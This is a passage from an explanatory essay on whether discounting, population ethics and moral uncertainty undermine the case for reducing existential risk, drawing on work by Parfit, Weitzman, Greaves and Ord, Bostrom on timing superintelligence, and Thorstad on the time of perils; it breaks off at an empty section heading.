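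### Partiality, saving and observed behaviour

Mogensen defends pure time preference by appealing to partiality. He cares more about his wife than about other people, but he doesn't think she has a higher moral status. In the same way, we might care more about our children than our grandchildren, and less about each later generation, without thinking that any of them has a lower moral status.

Parfit objected that having closer ties to some people than to others cannot justify discounting grave harms. Mogensen replies that relationships can matter even when lives are at stake. He gives the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people would divert it, but they would have a much stronger reason not to if the one were their own child.

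Parfit's other objection, that partiality does not fade at a constant rate, does more damage to the case for standard discounting. If our concern halved with every 25-year generation forever, this would amount to a discount rate of about 2.8% a year, and the far future would count for almost nothing. But most people think even strangers have some claim on them. If concern for distant descendants never fell below a thousandth of our concern for people today, 10²⁴ future lives would still count as 10²¹ lives today. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, asteroid detection would then beat bednets by a factor of about 11,000 instead of 11 million.

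Private donors also have difficulty appealing to partiality, because they are usually no more closely related to the children who need bednets than to people born centuries from now. Mogensen thinks these limits largely disappear when humanity decides as a whole, as it does about climate change, because everyone now alive can be seen as a community with ties to its own descendants. Partiality is therefore a stronger argument when countries negotiate a global treaty than when a donor chooses between charities.

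Another defence of pure time preference is that without it, morality would require absurd sacrifices. Nordhaus imagines a flaw in the climate system that will reduce world output by 0.01% a year from 2200. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, he calculates that, under Stern's assumptions, people today should pay 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove the flaw.

Cowen and Parfit answered this kind of objection by arguing that if a sacrifice is too great to demand of anyone, we should say so directly rather than claim that future people matter less. A higher η also reduces the sacrifice. Ng notes that Weitzman found an η of 3 reasonable, which gives a discount rate of 6% with 2% growth even if δ is zero. Discounting at that rate spares a poorer generation from having to save for a richer one, but it doesn't remove the demand to prevent extinction, because the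 lives at stake would be good however rich people were.

The third defence appeals to how people behave. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which the average adult discounts the future by about 33% a year, while economic models typically use around 5%. Applied to lives, a rate of 33% would make the deaths of eight billion people a century from now about 1/300 as bad as one death today, which nobody seems to believe. The experiments mostly measure how long people will wait for their own rewards, and market interest rates also reflect growth and risk. Neither is evidence of how much weight we should give to other people's lives.

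### What experts recommend

Economists are more divided than philosophers. For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed academics who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. Of the 627 they contacted, 185 gave quantitative answers.

| Recommendation | Median | Mean | Most common answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 0–8% |
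| Social discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 2% | 0–10% |

More than three-quarters of the experts surveyed found a social discount rate of 2% acceptable, but they disagreed more about pure time preference. About 38% recommended a pure time preference rate between 0 and 0.1%, and some of them may have followed Stern in allowing only for the risk of extinction. Drupp and colleagues asked about public projects that affect future generations and didn't mention human extinction. Still, half of the experts chose a rate of 0.5% or more, which would make an endless future count for no more than 200 years of the present.

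### Why the lowest rate dominates

Someone who is unsure which discount rate is right might be tempted to use the average. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed why this is a mistake. We should average the weights that the different rates give to a future benefit, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose that 1% and 5% are equally likely to be correct:

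| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Single rate that gives this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.008 | 0.19 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.00000000003 | 0.003 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | Practically 0 | 0.00002 | 1.1% |

The 1% and 5% rates average 3%, but the appropriate rate falls towards 1% over time because, after a few centuries, nearly all of the average weight comes from the 1% scenario.

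The economist Christian Gollier later found that the highest rate dominates instead if one compares projects by their expected value at the end of the period. He and Weitzman eventually agreed that the discount rate should decline towards its lowest possible value once a model specifies how people value consumption in each scenario.

Weitzman's original argument concerns uncertainty about the future return on capital. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* applies similar reasoning to pure time preference, and finds that even a tiny probability of a rate near zero can make the expected harm from climate change grow without limit. If someone is 99% sure that the right rate is 1% and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is zero, 10²⁴ future lives still count as 10²². Discounting would defeat the expected-value argument only if that person were extraordinarily confident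 in it. But this assumes that we should average over moral views as we average over economic forecasts, and someone who rejects a moral view may reasonably ask why it should determine nearly all of their decisions.

### The chance that nobody will be there

Even someone who gives every future life full weight should allow for the chance that those lives never happen. The hazard rate, the yearly probability that humanity ends, therefore works like a discount rate. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will die out before a benefit arrives, the benefit is worth 10% less in expectation.

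Ng considers Stern's figure of 0.1% "VERY excessive" and thinks the rate should be below 0.01%. He calculates what constant rates would imply:

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Ng argues that our species has already survived for about half a million years, and that the average vertebrate species lasts two to four million. Asteroids a kilometre or more across hit the Earth only about once in 500,000 years. This is good evidence that natural risks are low, but it is little evidence about dangers that people have only recently created. Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics together imply a yearly risk of about 0.14%, which is higher than Stern's figure.

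Stern's rate may therefore be reasonable for this century and far too high for the next 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that the danger from superintelligence may be confined to a single transition rather than recurring every year. Uncertainty about the rate also increases the time humanity can expect to last. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be the true constant rate, that time is 5,500 years, about three times what it would be if the rate were known to be the average of the two.

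But even Ng's upper limit is too high for the argument from the far future if the risk never falls. A constant yearly risk of 0.01% gives humanity an expected 10,000 years, or a trillion lives at ten billion a century, which is a hundredth of Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. Reaching that estimate would require a yearly risk of about one in a million. *The discount rate is not zero* expresses doubt that existential risk will fall to zero after a few dangerous centuries, but the expected future is still very long if there is a substantial chance that the risk will fall close to zero.

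### The paradox of doom

If a high risk of extinction makes the future less valuable, it might also weaken the case for reducing that risk. Growiec and Prettner develop this idea in a model where each person faces a constant chance of dying in each period, and humanity faces a separate constant chance of extinction.

To illustrate their model, suppose that each year individuals have a 2% chance of dying and humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out. A selfish person discounts the future by about 2.1% a year, because either event would prevent them from enjoying it. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves does not need to discount for their own death, because their children can enjoy what they leave behind. If births balance deaths, this person discounts only for extinction, at 0.1%, since extinction would leave no descendants to benefit. If the risk of extinction rises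 to 1%, this person's discount rate rises tenfold, while the selfish person's rises only from 2.1% to 3%.

Growiec and Prettner also consider the discount rate of a "selfish gene". A child carries only about half of each parent's genes, so even when births balance deaths, a child's birth does not fully offset a parent's death. The gene's discount rate therefore includes part of the risk of individual death as well as the full risk of extinction.

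They conclude that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction will become more impatient and less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. But they admit that people may still support a project if they believe it would lower the risk. The argument for reducing existential risk is meant to support such projects, so the paradox applies mainly to other long-term investments, such as roads or pensions.

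Ng had already illustrated the difference with a house threatened by bushfire. The greater the danger, the less sense it makes to redecorate, but the more sense it may make to clear the trees around the house. Whether a higher existential risk makes safety work more valuable depends on whether the work can reduce that risk. Suppose humanity faces two such risks, each 0.1% a year, and can eliminate only one. Eliminating it extends humanity's expected future from 500 years to 1,000. If the avoidable risk is 1% instead, eliminating it adds about 900 years. If the unavoidable risk is 1% and the avoidable one 0.1%, eliminating the avoidable risk adds only about nine years.

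Growiec and Prettner are still right about some safety work. A project that permanently cuts the total risk by a tenth adds about 111 years if the yearly risk is 0.1%, but only about 11 years if it is 1%. The philosopher David Thorstad has based a broader objection to longtermism on a similar point. *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016) likewise concludes that a higher risk can raise or lower our willingness to reduce it.

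The paper's explanation of why governments neglect extinction risk is more speculative. Growiec and Prettner derive their result from a model and offer no evidence that people who learn about extinction risk save less or oppose prevention. They also suggest that most decision-makers behave as if the risk were close to zero. If so, the risk cannot be making them impatient.

### Which rates defeat the argument

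The table shows the effect of different constant discount rates if humanity stays on Earth and ten billion people are born each century. The price column adds the eight billion people now alive to the discounted future lives and uses the earlier estimate that saving a life costs $4,000. The last column applies the rates to Bostrom's comparison of safety and delay, assuming that survival is otherwise likely.

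| Yearly discount rate | Discounted future lives | Most worth paying to cut extinction risk by one in a million | Delay worth accepting to cut existential risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 7 billion | $59 million | 8 months |
| 1% | 10 billion | $72 million | 1 year |
| 0.5% (median expert) | 20 billion | $112 million | 2 years |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 100 billion | $430 million | 10 years |
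| 0.01% (Ng's upper limit) | 1 trillion | $4 billion | 100 years |
| 0%, for a million years | 100 trillion | $400 billion | 10,000 years |

If only people now alive count, the highest price worth paying is $32 million. A discount rate of 1% therefore makes preventing extinction a little more than twice as valuable as it would be if only they counted. That gain is far smaller than the astronomical one Bostrom had in mind, and the acceptable delay falls from ten million years to one year.

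Space settlement could make some low discount rates less damaging to the case for reducing existential risk. Suppose humanity were certain to fill the Solar System 1,000 years from now, with 10¹⁹ lives per century, as in Greaves and MacAskill's scenario. At a discount rate of 1% a year, this future would be worth about 5 × 10¹⁴ lives, still too few for asteroid detection to match bednets. At 0.1%, it would be worth about 4 × 10¹⁹, so a one in 400 chance of settlement would be enough for asteroid detection to match them. But if settlement took 10,000 years, even certainty that it would happen would not be enough at 0.1%.

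A constant discount rate of 1% or more defeats the argument if one is nearly certain that the rate is correct. A rate of 0.1% usually does too, unless large-scale settlement comes soon. Discounting weakens the argument without defeating it if the rate eventually falls close to zero, if distant lives keep some minimum weight, or if the hazard has a reasonable chance of becoming very small.

Some choices don't depend on the discount rate. Ord considers a risky technology that would multiply the welfare of everyone in the future by the same factor if humanity survived its development. If it doubled everyone's welfare, expected value alone would favor developing it only if the chance of survival were above 50%. A discount rate changes the value of the future with and without the technology in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 50%.

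Discounting also makes little difference to people who fear that AI will kill everyone soon. At 1% a year, a death 20 years from now still counts 82% as much as a death today.

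## Whether lives that would otherwise not exist count, and how to act when unsure

Someone who gives every future life full weight can still reject the argument from the size of the future. If a government buries nuclear waste that will leak in 500 years, people living nearby will fall ill, and their suffering is a reason to bury it more carefully. Extinction has no such victims after the last generation, because nobody would exist to miss out on a life.

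The argument therefore assumes both that future people matter and that the absence of happy lives is a loss. If the second assumption is true, extinction would mean losing 100 trillion lives even on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. If it is false, the loss falls mainly on the eight billion people now alive and is more than 10,000 times smaller.

### Making people happy or making happy people

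On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so adding a happy person improves the world even if nobody else benefits. Person-affecting views hold instead, as the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) describes two versions. Presentists count only people who exist, or once did, when we make a decision, while necessitarians count only those who will exist whatever we decide. A child who will be born next year regardless counts for a necessitarian but not for a presentist. Neither version gives any weight to the lives that extinction would prevent.

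The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If ten billion people have excellent lives, each at a welfare level of 100, their total welfare is one trillion. If two trillion people have lives barely worth living, each at a level of 1, their total is two trillion, so on the total view their world is better. For any happy population, some larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Defenders of the total view reply that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable. They can't easily reply that the case is irrelevant, because the argument for preventing extinction relies on adding up welfare in the same way.

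Judging outcomes by average welfare avoids the repugnant conclusion but has absurd results of its own. If 100 people each have a welfare level of 100, adding one person in torment, at −100, lowers the average to about 98, while adding 100 people with good lives, at 50, lowers it to 75. On the average view, we should therefore prefer to add the tormented person.

Person-affecting views face the non-identity problem, which Parfit also made famous. Suppose a country can conserve its natural resources or use them up. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After two centuries of depletion, the country will contain only people who would never have been born under conservation. If their lives are worth living, depletion has not made any of them worse off. Some person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. These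 views imply that depletion did not make the future worse, which few people believe.

Some person-affecting views avoid this by comparing how well off the people in each future are, regardless of who they are. On these views, it matters whether a future population lives well or under tyranny, but not whether it exists. They can therefore justify work to prevent an AI dictatorship lasting millions of years, even though, on these views, extinction is bad only for its immediate victims.

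Many people also accept an asymmetry in which misery counts against creating a life but happiness does not count for it. It would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live in agony, but a couple wrong nobody by choosing not to have a happy child. If one in a thousand of 100 trillion future lives is miserable, the asymmetry implies that 100 billion lives count against humanity's survival and the other 99.9 trillion do not count in its favor. Extinction would then be an improvement as far as future people are concerned, unless happy lives can at least offset miserable ones.

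Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, reviews the main theories of population ethics and finds serious objections to each. Philosophers have also proved impossibility theorems, which show that no theory can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions all at once. Anyone who is certain that the total view is true, or that it is false, is probably overconfident.

### Forty years for each of six billion people

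Extinction is still a catastrophe on a person-affecting view. Bostrom (2003) estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life in total. He put this in the same broad range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, reducing existential risk is very important but does not outweigh everything else, and what people should work on depends on what they are best placed to do.

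Bostrom then considered whether some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, perhaps because researchers find a way to stop ageing. He thought giving this a probability below 1% would be overconfident. If those people could enjoy billions of years of much richer life, even a 1% chance would be worth an enormous amount to them. They would lose that chance if humanity went extinct, but also if they died of old age before the technology arrived. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

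### When to launch superintelligence

More than 20 years later, Bostrom returned to this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He sets aside future generations and asks how much risk people now alive should accept. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

His simplest model offers two choices: launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

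(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The launch is therefore worthwhile at any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%, or to 67% if life afterwards would also be twice as good.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In the basic version of this model, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

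Risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
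|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes five percentage points, and later years remove less. By the time the risk reaches 19%, another year would remove about two points, a benefit roughly offset by that year's deaths from ageing and disease. If safety work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that, under the model, it is better to launch at a 69% risk of killing everyone.

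In this model, pure time preference favours a later launch, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a time preference of 3% a year lengthens the justified wait from zero to 29 years. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, time preference can favour an earlier launch. The old and the sick also have more to gain from speed than the young, who can wait longer.

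Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the actual system. He therefore tends to favour reaching that point quickly and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that the models are not enough to decide policy, because a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects.

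How long to delay advanced AI depends heavily on whether future people count. Suppose success leads to 100 trillion future lives of a century each, and no other catastrophe threatens in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait on the total view is about 90 years, by which time the risk is around 0.004%. On the person-affecting model, which counts only people now alive, the best wait is nine years, with a remaining risk of 19%. Research that makes AI safer is worthwhile on both views, but their implications for a long halt differ sharply. Someone who starts at 95%, close to the estimates of MIRI's research leaders, should wait about 15 years even on the person-affecting model.

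Damon Binder's earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), had a similar implication. Binder found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people should accept more. Spreading safety techniques could then encourage some developers to take gambles they would otherwise have avoided.

### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe to live to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

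In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out most of living people's preferences about the future, such as wanting their children to have happy lives and the world to go on. Bostrom argues that the effects of concern for relatives may roughly cancel, because people who want more time for their children's sake may also want a cure for their dying parents. This is a reasonable reply about living relatives, but it doesn't address people's wish for humanity to continue after they and those relatives have died.

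Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. This objection is stronger against the assumption that no later generation matters than against the 97% figure, because earlier generations had no technology that offered anything like a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years.

Commenters also pointed out that the basic model has only two outcomes after a launch, long life or death. If the people who controlled the AI enslaved everyone else, the result could be worse than death, and the acceptable risk would fall. Others wanted the model to give more weight to medical research that could extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in such research would justify a longer wait.

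He also wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He was working out what follows from one part of a more complicated morality. Deciding how to combine that part with the rest is harder.

### Acting on more than one theory

A common proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. People lock their bicycles even when they don't expect them to be stolen that day, because locking them takes little effort. Similarly, a moral theory that is probably false may deserve attention when a great deal would be at stake if it were true.

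To maximise expected choiceworthiness, one rates how strongly each theory favours each option, multiplies each rating by one's credence in the theory (degree of belief, expressed as a probability), adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Greaves and Ord apply the method to theories about which outcomes are better and call it maximising expected moral value.

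Suppose a donor has $80 million. The donor could buy bednets, which save one life per $4,000, and save 20,000 people. Or the donor could fund a safety project that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. In expectation, that saves 8,000 living people and, if 100 trillion lives are still to come, 100 million future ones. The donor has 90% credence in a person-affecting view and 10% in the total view.

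| | Credence | Bednets | Safety project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | 90% | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Total view | 10% | 20,000 | about 100 million |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 20,000 | about 10 million |

The safety project comes out ahead by a factor of about 500, even though the donor is 90% confident that bednets are better. A credence of one in 8,000 in the total view would be enough to put it ahead.

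The donor could instead follow whichever theory seems most likely, and buy bednets. But the result then depends on how the donor divides up the theories. If the donor splits the 90% equally among ten versions of the person-affecting view, each gets 9%, and the total view becomes the most likely theory at 10%. The rule now favours the safety project, even though the donor's confidence in the total view has not changed.

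### Greaves and Ord's result

Greaves and Ord show that the donor's case follows a general pattern. On the total view, the stakes keep growing with the number of possible future people. On presentist, necessitarian and average views, the case for risking humanity's survival has a fixed upper limit, such as the benefit to people now alive. So if the future population is large enough, any credence above zero in the total view is enough for that view to determine the choice.

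They also check whether real populations are large enough. In their example, the present generation gives up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to lower the probability of imminent extinction by one in 100,000:

- Seven billion people lose the equivalent of seven million lives' worth of welfare.
- Humanity can expect to last a million years, with seven billion people per century, so 70 trillion lives are at stake.
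- Lowering the risk by one in 100,000 saves 700 million of those lives in expectation.

The benefit is 100 times the sacrifice, leaving a net gain of 99 times the sacrifice. The sacrifice is worthwhile if credence in the total view is more than about 1% of credence in person-affecting views. Under assumptions that Greaves and Ord consider fairly conservative, the threshold for settling 100,000 planets is one in 100 million.

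The prevailing theory could be a critical-level view rather than the total view. On critical-level views, a life adds value only if its welfare is above a certain level, usually higher than zero. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 40% in a critical level of 30 should act as if they had 80% credence in a critical level of 15. If the average future life has a welfare of 10, future lives count as an average loss of 5 each, and their large number is a reason to prefer extinction. Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to expect future lives to be better than that.

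The asymmetry raises a similar difficulty. Greaves and Ord's list of theories does not include it, and their result may not hold for it because the expected number of miserable lives also grows with the population. Suppose someone has 10% credence in the total view and 90% in the asymmetry, and a miserable life is as bad as a happy one is good. The method then favours survival only if fewer than one future life in 11 is miserable. Moral uncertainty therefore gives people who are neutral about creating happy lives more reason to prevent extinction, but it may not do so for people who also think it is bad to create miserable ones.

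### Whether theories share a scale

Adding up ratings from different theories requires a common unit, and critics doubt that there is one. Greaves and Ord compare a population of four people at a welfare level of 50 with one of 16 people at 25. The average view favours the small population by 25, and the total view favours the large one by 200. With equal credence in both views, the large population gets the higher combined rating. But the average view doesn't require that scale. Multiplying its ratings by a million would preserve its ranking and give the small population the higher combined rating.

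The total view and the person-affecting view, at least, share a natural unit of value, which is how good it is to cure a living person of a disease. Supporters of both views can agree on that and disagree only about who else counts. The donor's calculation uses this unit.

The alternative is to rescale the theories so that the choice has equal stakes under each. If each theory assigns 1 to its preferred option and 0 to the other, bednets score 0.9 and the safety project 0.1, and the astronomical numbers no longer matter. Greaves and Ord find that under approaches of this kind, whether the total view prevails depends on the rescaling method. Anyone who argues that a low credence in the total view is enough to favor the safety project has to defend the common unit as well as the credence.

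### Control by the theory with the highest stakes

Even with a common unit, the method gives the most influence to whichever theory has the highest stakes. Someone could invent a theory on which setting cats on fire is immensely good. If its stakes were high enough, a person following the method would have to burn cats even when more than 99.9999% sure that this is terrible. Greaves and Ord accept that such cases count against the method.

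They think the total view is different because many philosophers take it seriously, and suggest that an honest enquirer should probably give it a credence of at least 1%. Acting on a 1% credence is more like buying home insurance than obeying a madman. In the donor's case, 1% is far more than the required one in 8,000. But with 10²⁴ future lives, a credence of one in 80 trillion would be enough, and the insurance comparison no longer fits. The tiny probability that the safety project succeeds is a separate difficulty.

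The method also brings back a form of the repugnant conclusion. Under it, even someone with a tiny credence in the total view or a critical-level view should prefer a sufficiently vast population of lives barely above the relevant critical level to any smaller, flourishing one. Greaves and Ord think this is a better reason to reject the method than their result about extinction. They would prefer to modify it for extreme cases but have not worked out a replacement, and they say it is not unreasonable to reject the method altogether.

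### Parliaments and divided budgets

Some philosophers try to prevent any one theory from dominating the decision. In a moral parliament, which Bostrom developed with Ord, each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. The donor's parliament has 90 person-affecting delegates and ten for the total view. Under simple majority rule, the 90 could spend everything on bednets. Bostrom therefore proposed that delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. The ten could then trade their assumed 10% chance of directing the whole $80 million for a guaranteed $8 million.

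They might get more by trading. If they care little about which health charity receives the rest, they can give up their votes on that question in return for a larger safety budget. They could also propose a pandemic project that protects future generations and saves nearly as many living people as bednets would.

Worldview diversification is a simpler approach, in which a funder divides its money among several moral outlooks and tries to do as much good as possible by the standards of each. Coefficient Giving adopted it partly because it did not want its entire budget to depend on one set of contested assumptions. The donor in the example below divides money according to credence in each outlook, but a funder can use other rules.

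| How the donor decides | Share of the $80 million for the safety project |
|---|---|
| Most likely theory | 0% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, with a common unit | 100% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, with an equal say for each theory | 0% |
| Worldview diversification, in proportion to credence | 10% |
| Moral parliament, with bargaining | About 10%, or more through trades |

These shares apply only if bednets do more for people now alive than AI safety does. At Lifland's rough estimate of $375 per life saved through AI safety, $80 million would save about 213,000 living people, compared with 20,000 through bednets. The person-affecting and total views would then both favor safety, so all five methods would give it all the money. The choice of method matters most to rationalists who think the danger to people now alive is not enough on its own to justify their priorities.

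A budget is also much easier to divide than a decision about when to launch superintelligence, which humanity can do only once. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. If one maximises expected choiceworthiness, a 10% credence in the total view lengthens the best wait from nine years to about 65. A parliament would have to bargain over the date. Its person-affecting delegates might accept a few more years' wait in return for faster medical research, which would keep more people alive until the launch.

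## Whether lowering risk now secures a long future

Preventing extinction this century gives 100 trillion people a chance to live only if humanity also survives the thousands of centuries in which they would be born. Similarly, pulling a stranger out of a river saves decades of life only if the stranger isn't about to die of something else.

Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high have the least reason to expect such a long future.

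### If the risk never changes

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model that Ord developed. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk of extinction is the same in every century, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. A century's value counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

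If existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century. At 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were:

- If humanity survives this century, it gains v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which add up to v/r.
- The project raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r.
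- The project is therefore worth f × r × v/r = f × v.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth the same whatever the level of risk. At 20%, the cut lowers the risk to 18%. Surviving the century is worth 5v, where v is the value of one century, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. At 2%, surviving is worth 50v, but the cut removes only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even eliminating all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one extra century.

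Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. The reduction is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2% per century and 0.05v if it is 20%.

Prevention can still be worth funding under these assumptions. With ten billion lives per century and a constant 20% risk per century, surviving this century secures 50 billion lives in expectation. Lowering this century's risk by one in a million is then worth 50,000 lives, or $200 million at $4,000 per life. That is about six times the $32 million limit that applies if only people now alive count, but only 0.05% of the $400 billion that a secure million-year future would justify. Thorstad accepts that some projects may be worth funding for the sake of the present generation alone, but he denies that they have astronomical value.

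### Growth and lasting protection

Thorstad finds that lowering risk now is worth more if later centuries are better than this one, but that growth adds much less when the risk is high. With a 20% risk every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, 4.5v if it grows with the square of time, and about 60v if it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction. With cubic growth and a risk of 0.2%, the same cut is worth about 75 million v. The difference is so large because most of the value in a growing future comes late, and a civilisation that faces a 20% risk every century will probably not survive to reach it.

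Even a permanent reduction in risk adds little value if the reduction is small. Permanently cutting the risk per century from 20% to 18% is worth only 0.56v. Cutting it to 2% would be worth 45v, but it is hard to imagine an institution founded today that could keep it that low forever.

However, the protection doesn't have to last if it carries humanity through a dangerous period. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report by Muñoz Morán for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the model to actions with temporary effects, such as a law limiting AI computing power that the next government repeals after five years. In one example, the yearly risk is about 0.22% for a century and 0.01% afterwards, and humanity can last at most 10,000 years. A policy that halves the risk for five years adds about 29 years to humanity's expected future. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.22%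 indefinitely, the same policy would add about two and a half years.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a species has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000v, compared with 5v if the risk stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is therefore worth 0.02 × 10,000v = 200v. That is 2,000 times the value of the same cut under a constant 20% risk, entirely because of the assumption about later centuries.

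The table shows how the value of the one-tenth cut depends on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk then falls. The risk is 20% per century until the danger ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

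Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should spend a great deal on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad also sees a tension in the hypothesis. Most people who think existential risk is high blame powerful new technologies. Since future technologies will probably be more powerful still, these people need to explain why the risk will fall by a factor of a thousand or more instead of rising.

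### Wiser institutions and richer societies

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent who may grow up to be more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains how this would reduce the risk so far and so quickly. He considers two of the virtues Ord has in mind:

- **Unity.** A world government would care about everyone's safety, while a national government cares mainly about its own citizens. But the largest countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so Thorstad thinks unification would make prevention at most 20 times as important to those in charge.
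- **Patience.** Some countries have commissioners or citizens' assemblies to represent future generations. Thorstad doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

Even if concern rose twentyfold and risk fell twentyfold as a result, the risk would drop only from 20% to 1% per century, and the one-tenth cut would be worth 2v. But Thorstad probably underrates unity. Much of the danger from weapons and AI comes from rivals who each fear falling behind, and a common authority could remove their reason to race. It is unclear how much danger would remain.

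Wealth may also make people more careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. A rich society should therefore move workers and researchers from producing consumer goods to producing safety. Existential risk would first rise with growth and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Under some conditions, it would fall fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

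Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has three doubts. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption drives the risk, but the dangers people fear most come from technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. And the model describes what a society would do if it allocated its resources optimally, although every country would prefer to let the others pay for global safety.

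*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) answers the first doubt with a newer version of the theory. It treats technology as the source of danger and still finds that the best policy can produce a Kuznets curve, in which risk rises and then falls. It adds that faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous stage. In the paper's 2025 version, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. But the fall in risk still depends largely on governments acting sensibly, and many rationalists are alarmed about AI because they think governments are not doing so.

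### Space settlement

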